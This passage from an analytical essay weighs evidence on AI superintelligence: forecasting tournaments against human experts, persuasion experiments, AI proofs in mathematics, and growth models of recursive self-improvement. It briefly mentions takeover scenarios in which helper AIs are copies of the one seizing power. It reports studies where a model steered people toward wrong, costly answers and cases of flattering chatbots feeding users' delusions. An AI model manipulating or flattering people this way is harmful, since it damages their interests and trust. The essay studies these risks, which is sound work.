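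The comparison also assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. In many takeover scenarios, the systems people would turn to for help are copies of the one trying to take over.

### Irreducible error

The other reason is that many tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In forecasting, this limit is the irreducible error, which remains even after perfect use of the available information. Narayanan, like Grace, gives the example of the weather, which nobody can predict precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit in them.

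The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how such a limit works. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose there are 100 elections, and the best possible reading of the polls gives the incumbent a 70% chance in each. About 70 incumbents will win. A forecaster who says 70% every time can expect a score of

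0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Getting the probability right reduces the first term to zero, but the second term remains. If the true chance is 70%, a good human team that says 65% scores 0.2125, so a machine with the same information can beat it by only 0.0025. A pundit who says 95% scores 0.2725, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

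Better information changes the limit. Suppose closer study shows that the incumbent has a 95% chance in half of the elections and a 45% chance in the other half. The average is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart scores (0.0475 + 0.2475) / 2, or 0.1475. If the machine could find that pattern in polls available to everyone, it would easily beat the human team. So a machine's possible lead depends on how much useful information people fail to extract.

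Real scores cannot answer that question on their own. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. Lower scores are better. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and that a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were 0.017 ahead of the best AI, at about 0.085. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so we don't know how much of that 0.085 is irreducible error. The only practical way to find out is to see whether any person or machine can do much better.

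### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger and doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay in 2025 on the blog of the AI Futures Project. He answered the charge of incoherence by borrowing from a half-joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale. A snake may be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and a hot-air balloon is enormous but floats. A person standing on a train is, in a sense, larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Alexander wrote that there may similarly be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

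In response to the charge of impossibility, Alexander accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit to fall at the level humans have reached. The best person in a city usually beats the best person in a village, and the best in the world beats both. Forecasting has also improved. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified superforecasters, and better ways of combining many people's forecasts came later. Alexander suggested that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at individual superforecasters. Evolution did not select people for good Brier scores, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the best score possible. He conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example, since people are more likely to be near the limit there than in, say, generating energy.

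Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in the guide on AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander mostly did not address their argument. He had argued about what evolution did to human brains, but their point was that biology does not set the limits of human ability. They agreed that human performance keeps improving and considered this central to their view. They also had not meant that irreducible error is fixed, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They claimed that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained people with fairly simple software can make forecasts nearly as good as the available data allow.

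The comparison with size answers the charge of incoherence well, but it doesn't address irreducible error. Alexander's history of forecasting supports both sides. Forecasting advanced through methods and tools that people adopted, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But at each stage, people could have wrongly believed they were near the limit. It is also hard to check whether people are near the limit today if it moves whenever data or training improves. The predictions of April 2025 are easier to check because they compare AI with trained people who have only simple tools.

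### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. The closest test is a series of tournaments in which the forecasting site Metaculus pits AI programs ("bots") against its Pros, forecasters it selects for their track record.

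Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Ten Pros answered 99 questions on subjects including elections, economics, technology and sport, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. They answered in the last hour and a half before a question closed, so they sometimes had slightly fresher news. Metaculus used a separate set of questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined their forecasts into one team forecast.

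On each question the bot team scored 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The table adds the latest season, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows what each score means when the Pros gave the correct outcome a 70% chance.

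| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the two 2026 seasons, the Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better. The Pros gave the more accurate forecast on 64% of that season's questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in spring, and Wilson found that four of the ten did so in summer.

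Results on ForecastBench support the same conclusion, but it is a weaker test. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater equalled superforecasters on it. The system searched the news, used a supervising AI to reconcile conflicting forecasts and statistically corrected the model's biases. In July 2026 several more systems reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which no AI had done before.

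The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the newest AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although their normal method depends on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the criticism is sound, and it is relevant here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was chiefly about teams.

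Another complaint is that AI systems may simply copy the market. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it saw. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and superforecasters did better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, supports the concern. It examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that demonstrably beat the market prices it was shown, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching superforecasters on those questions may therefore mean only that both stayed close to the same price. Alexander himself wrote in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that a real victory for the machines would look like huge profits on prediction markets.

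Some results are better for AI. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, on 20 August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

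The claim that bots equal human forecasters has better support than the claim that they beat them. A bot that finishes ahead of individual people in a contest has not beaten a team of them, and bots have not finished ahead in any Metaculus season with Pros. The prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. It has also not been tested cleanly, because most of these questions were not about geopolitics and they usually resolved within a few months.

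The next few seasons should help test the reasoning behind the prediction. If people are already close to the limit, the bots should level off near zero. If Alexander is right, they should pass the Pros and keep improving. The latest two scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the change between them could easily be chance. Testing a team of Pros and bots working together would also show how much people still add.

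AI is weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that researchers he spoke to think AI still trails top superforecasters. Planning requires comparing what would happen under different choices, so this skill matters more for gaining power than the ability to predict who will win an election.

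An AI that is only as accurate as a team of superforecasters can still have a large practical advantage. Alexander notes that hiring such a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and an AI can answer far more questions in that time.

### The persuasion prediction

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Most experiments do not test this. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without being manipulated. These results are little help in judging whether an AI could talk an employee into handing over a password. The researchers said their tests were not realistic enough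 to settle that question.

A much larger experiment has the same limitation, because participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The experiment covered 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than tailoring the arguments to the individual. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

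Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid Americans for correct answers in an online quiz while a partner tried to steer each person towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The experiment involved 1,242 people. Quiz takers followed the AI's suggestion about 68% of the time and the human's about 60% of the time, and they earned less when the AI steered them towards wrong answers.

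In that experiment, a long-outdated AI was better than people at persuading others to make a choice that lost them money. This is evidence against the prediction, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not trained salespeople or con artists. Quiz takers also had little reason to resist advice about a trivia question, whereas most people are wary of a stranger who asks for their savings. For a direct test, researchers would have to try to talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics board should allow.

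Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They also wrote that harms from chatbots that flatter their users had surprised most observers. These harms include "AI psychosis", in which long conversations seem to feed a person's delusions. Those users may have acted against their own interests without any AI trying to persuade them. Nobody knows how much a trained human would have influenced the same people over the same number of hours, so the prediction remains open.

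### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed more broadly that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it has in chess. In 2026, research mathematics began to look like one of those tasks.

Forecasters did not expect this. In *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews a January prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, with news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster thought the prediction had clearly failed, but the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters earlier that summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems.

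On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. People chose the problems but had little part in finding the proofs. The model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026). So it made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project, which promotes such checking, noted in November.

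The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October, was a single result of great importance. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps must always grow exponentially, as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis.

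OpenAI's AI disproved the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is still far too many for any computer but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

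People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic worked on the proof with Claude and announced it in November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. The hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a larger family of functions. On the same day, people working without AI announced a separate proof of the generalised version.

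Of these cases, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a person and an AI worked together, as in "co-superintelligence", and the other announcement suggests that people could have solved the problem alone. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to reconcile with their view. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years and already had computers to help them, but an AI found the decisive idea without their help. People later simplified the proof.

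Mathematics does share important features with chess. A proof is right or wrong, so there is none of the irreducible error that affects election forecasts. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so an AI can try a great many approaches and learn which ones work. Mathematics also needs no laboratory and no new data. In his July talk, Narayanan made a similar distinction between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not. He expected AI to keep improving at the verifiable kind.

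But he also called creativity the clearest example of something hard to verify, and said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but the 3-SAT algorithm is hard to treat as a small one. Perhaps nobody knows how to measure creativity in general, but developers do not need to if they can check the result. Finding a new algorithm may take great originality even though a computer can verify the proof line by line.

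The results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim because other valuable tasks, including finding flaws in software and making programs run faster, also have answers that are hard to find and easy to check. One more field cannot refute their claim, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not specify how many "few" means. The results also do not show that AI can far surpass people at tasks where checking is slow or depends on judgement, such as running a clinical trial or deciding which problems are worth solving.

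### Work that is hard to check

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on this other kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reported giving them tasks from its own research and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

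In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This is a serious weakness when there is no automatic check, because a model that cannot tell which of two reports is better has no good way to improve its own.

The study covers one organisation's work, graded by the people who normally do it. The models it tested included public ones such as Fable 5.2 and Astra, whereas unreleased models wrote OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and found the 3-SAT algorithm. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires AI to stop near the level of well-equipped people, and results from a model that has not yet reached that level cannot show whether it would stop there.

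The result does count against the idea that AI that is superhuman at proving theorems must be nearly superhuman at everything else. One possible reason for the gap is that research staff learn on the job, while models may not. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test of this ability in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch found little evidence that they learned from experience, and it plans to use the game to detect when that changes.

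## Could AI that does AI research become superintelligent quickly?

AI can speed up AI research before it matches people at every other kind of work. Whether recursive self-improvement would then lead quickly to superintelligence depends largely on whether better AI adds researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find. The most detailed published models suggest that fully automating AI research would probably make AI progress several times faster, but they imply only about a 20% to 30% chance of superintelligence within roughly a year.

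### The feedback loop

Even if each machine designs a better one, as Good imagined, the result need not be an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Current versions of the argument use a model from the economics of innovation to work out whether the gains would grow or shrink. In the simplest version, computing power stays fixed and only software improves. Software here means algorithms, data, training methods and anything else that gets more out of the same computers. It counts as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI.

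Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, the total must grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, for software to double once. The next doubling then needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last one, so a fixed number of human researchers would take 1.41 times as long. If AI does the research, the last doubling also doubled the workforce, so the next one takes only 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. For any r, each doubling with AI doing the research takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

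The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | twice | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |

At r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.707) months, which is also about 20. Real progress couldn't keep up this pace, because the twentieth doubling would have to take about six hours, leaving little time to train and test a new model. Software also has a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point out that no program will ever give a basic calculator the abilities of a top human expert. In their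 model, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

A limit on software efficiency does not rule out an intelligence explosion if the limit is high enough. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over AI research. They get part of this range by comparing AI with human learning, which seems to need far less computation, and the rest by considering how much better than the brain a learning system could be. They call the result a massive remaining uncertainty.

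### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from what people have achieved so far. If research effort in a field doubled while its software doubled 1.4 times, r was 1.4. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared the two growth rates across several areas of machine learning and computer science and found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

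To turn this kind of evidence into a single estimate, Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's figure for image-recognition software and adjusted it five times.

| Starting point or adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example with fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
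| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines, which used to open up easy new ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns to research get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the first jump in speed.

The median is so close to 1 that a small change in any step could reverse the result. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 depends on how many extra copies of an AI a more capable model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a multiplier of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The researchers used 2, although they trusted the experiments more. With 1.7, the final estimate would be almost exactly 1.

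Davidson and Houlden describe the model in their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they have little confidence in its specific numbers. Some of the model's inputs are based on guesses by five employees of AI companies. A commenter on LessWrong worried that readers would mistake the paper's formal presentation for evidence.

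More historical data may not do much to settle whether r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reviews estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error). All of the estimates leave a substantial chance that r is above 1, but they rest on weak data and models that leave out important influences. For example, computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. An experiment could separate their effects by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power.

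### How much progress in a year?

The formula in the worked example assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month, but researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share computers. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply the exponent by p, which they estimate at about 0.3, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With this correction, the endless series of doublings at r = 2 would take five years instead of 20 months. At their median of r = 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

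Most of the speed in their median case comes from the initial jump. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys and simple models mostly suggested this would make software progress 5 to 28 times faster. They chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

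At eight times the recent pace, one year would bring eight years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so this equals four years of overall AI progress. That would happen even if r were exactly 1 and the pace never increased again. So people who doubt that r is above 1 can still expect a large acceleration, unless they also doubt the initial jump.

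Simulations with the full range of inputs gave about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress. Three years of progress separated GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent for a few paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT. The simulations assume that the company never pauses to check that the new systems are safe or legal, or to give people time to understand them. They also assume that computing power stops growing, which lowers the estimates.

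Three years of progress would probably not be enough for superintelligence. In a rough comparison with *AI 2027*, Davidson and Houlden guess that an AI vastly better than the best people at AI research is about six years of progress beyond full automation, and that superintelligence in every cognitive field is about ten years beyond it. Given those guesses, their model gives about a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year through better software alone. They think even 30 years of progress in one year would require a new kind of AI, so their results offer little support for a takeoff that lasts days.

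### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method for the *AI 2027* scenario. They guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or additional computing power for training. They then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the research.

They started with a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. They assumed that one would exist in March 2027.

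| Next milestone | Time people alone would need | Speed-up from AI, at the start and end of the step | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

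In the middle row, 19 years of human research would take nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The speed-up grows during the step, so the forecast is four months. Together, the three steps cover about 118 years of human research in 13 months.

The uncertainty around these medians is enormous. The 80% interval for how long people would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a note added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

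That month they and their colleagues published a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with a slower median takeoff. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the original forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, much like the r = 2 case in the worked example. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only thing driving progress. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the original forecast.

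The main reason for the change was a new estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste. The estimate is based on how fast past systems went from matching weak human performers to matching strong ones on various tasks. The new model also includes growth in computing power, so a takeoff can continue even when the software loop weakens.

Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI taking over all the coding at a leading company, and a 60% chance within three years. Both figures are higher than the model's 26% and 43%, because he expects factors it omits, such as automated chip production, to speed up progress. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments but trusts the model less on takeoff than on when automation will begin.

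That date is also uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a group that evaluates AI systems, found that changing one input of the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier start makes the question more urgent, but it does not show that superintelligence would follow quickly.

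### Do ideas get too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his 2024 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. Good's argument works only if large improvements continue over many generations of machines. Thorstad says this is an extraordinary claim that requires much stronger evidence than the observation that cleverer machines would be better at designing machines.

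His main evidence against it is that progress in most fields takes more and more effort. He cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. If each improvement makes the next one harder, a machine's self-improvement may slow down.

But the growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. At r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, yet progress still accelerates. The same is true of chips. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times over the period. That implies an r of about 5. Thorstad's evidence shows that improvement gets harder, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster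 than the AI workforce.

Thorstad has a better argument about how much intelligence grows as inputs grow. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. A millionfold improvement in software might therefore make a system only moderately more intelligent.

How damaging this is depends on the scale used to measure capability. A chess program that gains 400 Elo points multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in its rating is exponential growth in its odds. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much more research an AI gets done, and nobody has measured this well for systems beyond human level. Davidson and Houlden had to convert capability into an equivalent number of extra copies, and the disputed multiplier of 2 came from that conversion.

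Thorstad's complaint about the burden of proof also remains persuasive. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the efficiency gains in their model are much larger than any on record. Even at the cautious end of their range, software improves a millionfold before it reaches its limits. Epoch AI found that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

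### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. A thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would each have a thousandth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden represent this with the formula

research effort = L^α × C^(1 − α),

where L is labour, C is the computing power available for experiments and α is the importance of labour, which they set at 0.5. If C is fixed, making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies progress by √30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they also get in one another's way, and multiplies it by about 2.8. So in this formula 900 times as much labour makes research only about 15 times faster.

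Holding computing power fixed also weakens the feedback loop. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for everything else, each doubling would take about 22% less time than the last if only labour mattered (α = 1), but only about 3% less at α = 0.5. At α = 0.4, each doubling would take longer than the last, so there would be no software explosion.

The formula may still overestimate progress, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If experiments take up a fifth of the time in a research project and nothing can shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers could finish the project only five times as fast. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI developers. One version of their model implied that it can do so readily, but a version that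 accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models implied that it hardly can.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a fixed stock of computers could run more and more of them. AI researchers could also test ideas on smaller models, find bugs before a run starts and choose more promising experiments. However, some ideas work only at large scale. Davidson and Houlden note that the most important experiments need about as much computing power as training a leading model, and companies have not been able to run more of these experiments over time because leading models have grown too.

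In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much researchers could speed up discovery by choosing better hypotheses to test. Each simulated researcher picks the best available hypothesis some fraction of the time and otherwise chooses at random, and every test takes the same time whoever runs it. A researcher who picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time, however many useless hypotheses there are. When tests took 100 times as long, even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed nearly 100 times as long to finish.

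The simulation shows the bottleneck clearly, but its limit follows from the assumption that researchers cannot invent hypotheses that nobody had listed or design quicker tests. Those are among the main things a much better scientist would do. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields. AI research is one of them, although its largest experiments can run for months.

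Davidson and Houlden also checked whether the time needed to train each new model would stop the process. When they modelled a company that used some of its software gains to shorten training instead of improving capability, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. Fixed computing power is therefore the more serious objection, and it is strongest against a takeoff that relies on software alone. A company that kept buying computers during the takeoff would be less limited by computing power, but it would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

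### Would better AI research lead to superintelligence?

Narayanan's objection would apply even if r were high. In the July 2026 talk that AI as Normal Technology published, he said people treat recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as one thing. He argued that none of the four implies any of the others. He compared people who do this to explorers who use a single name for a group of islands, which does no harm while the islands are far away but causes confusion as the ship gets close.

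Recursive self-improvement can mean very different things. A language model might propose thousands of small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search, an automated search for the best settings that computer scientists have done for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the worldwide research community, whose hundreds of thousands of members all contribute ideas that companies use. A company could announce the first kind while still being far from the second.

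He expects AI to improve mainly at tasks that are easy to verify, so he thinks self-improvement would do more for speed and efficiency than for creativity and judgement. He suggested that sleeping on a problem can help because people improve how they represent it while they work on it, and that current models cannot do this. He presented these ideas as hypotheses that still need testing.

The growth model can't capture this distinction because it measures software by a single number. Davidson and Houlden assume that more efficient training will keep improving capabilities as it has in recent years, though they admit this may be optimistic. If efficiency improved a thousandfold but judgement barely improved, r would look high even though the AI remained a poor research director.

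Kokotajlo and Lifland partly agree with Narayanan. They expect AI to take over coding before it can choose experiments well, because code is easier to check. They give a 30% chance that getting from one to the other will require a scientific advance, but they differ from Narayanan on how long that advance would take. Kokotajlo thinks that learning on the job and learning from little data may be weaknesses of current AI, but he expects research to overcome such weaknesses soon after AI automation speeds it up.

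Narayanan is right that one of the four does not guarantee the others. His distinction is most convincing for the modest kind of self-improvement. An AI that could replace the entire research community would already have the creativity and judgement he thinks are missing. It would therefore be humanlike in many of the ways he cares about, and it could work on the rest. He also treats economic transformation as separate because it faces obstacles outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, that AI research cannot remove.

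### What "fast" and "continuous" mean

Two long debates show how much people can disagree about takeoff while using the same words. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky then had in mind a takeoff even shorter than the one in *AI 2027*. Luuk quotes a premise from Yudkowsky's writing that year that self-improvement, past a critical point, reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

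Hanson also expected fast change. Extrapolating from the earlier jumps to farming and industry, he thought the world economy might one day double every week to every month. But he disputed that one project could leave the rest of the world behind, because he thought useful knowledge consists of many small pieces spread across organisations that trade with and copy one another. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let a single AI outgrow everyone else combined, so his position required growth to be local as well as fast. The models of Davidson and Houlden and the AI Futures Project each follow one leading developer, so they do not show whether its rivals keep up.

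In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated "continuous" takeoff in a series of conversations that MIRI published. Christiano holds that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. A takeoff that is continuous in this sense can still be very quick. The r = 2 curve, for example, has no jumps, but the takeoff it describes would be over in less than two years.

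Christiano's view implies that AI will have large economic effects before the fastest stage. If a software explosion happened inside one company while the world economy was still growing at its usual rate, he would be wrong, even if every new model were only slightly better than the last. Yudkowsky expected AI to have fairly little effect on the economy until close to the end, so that outcome would not surprise him.

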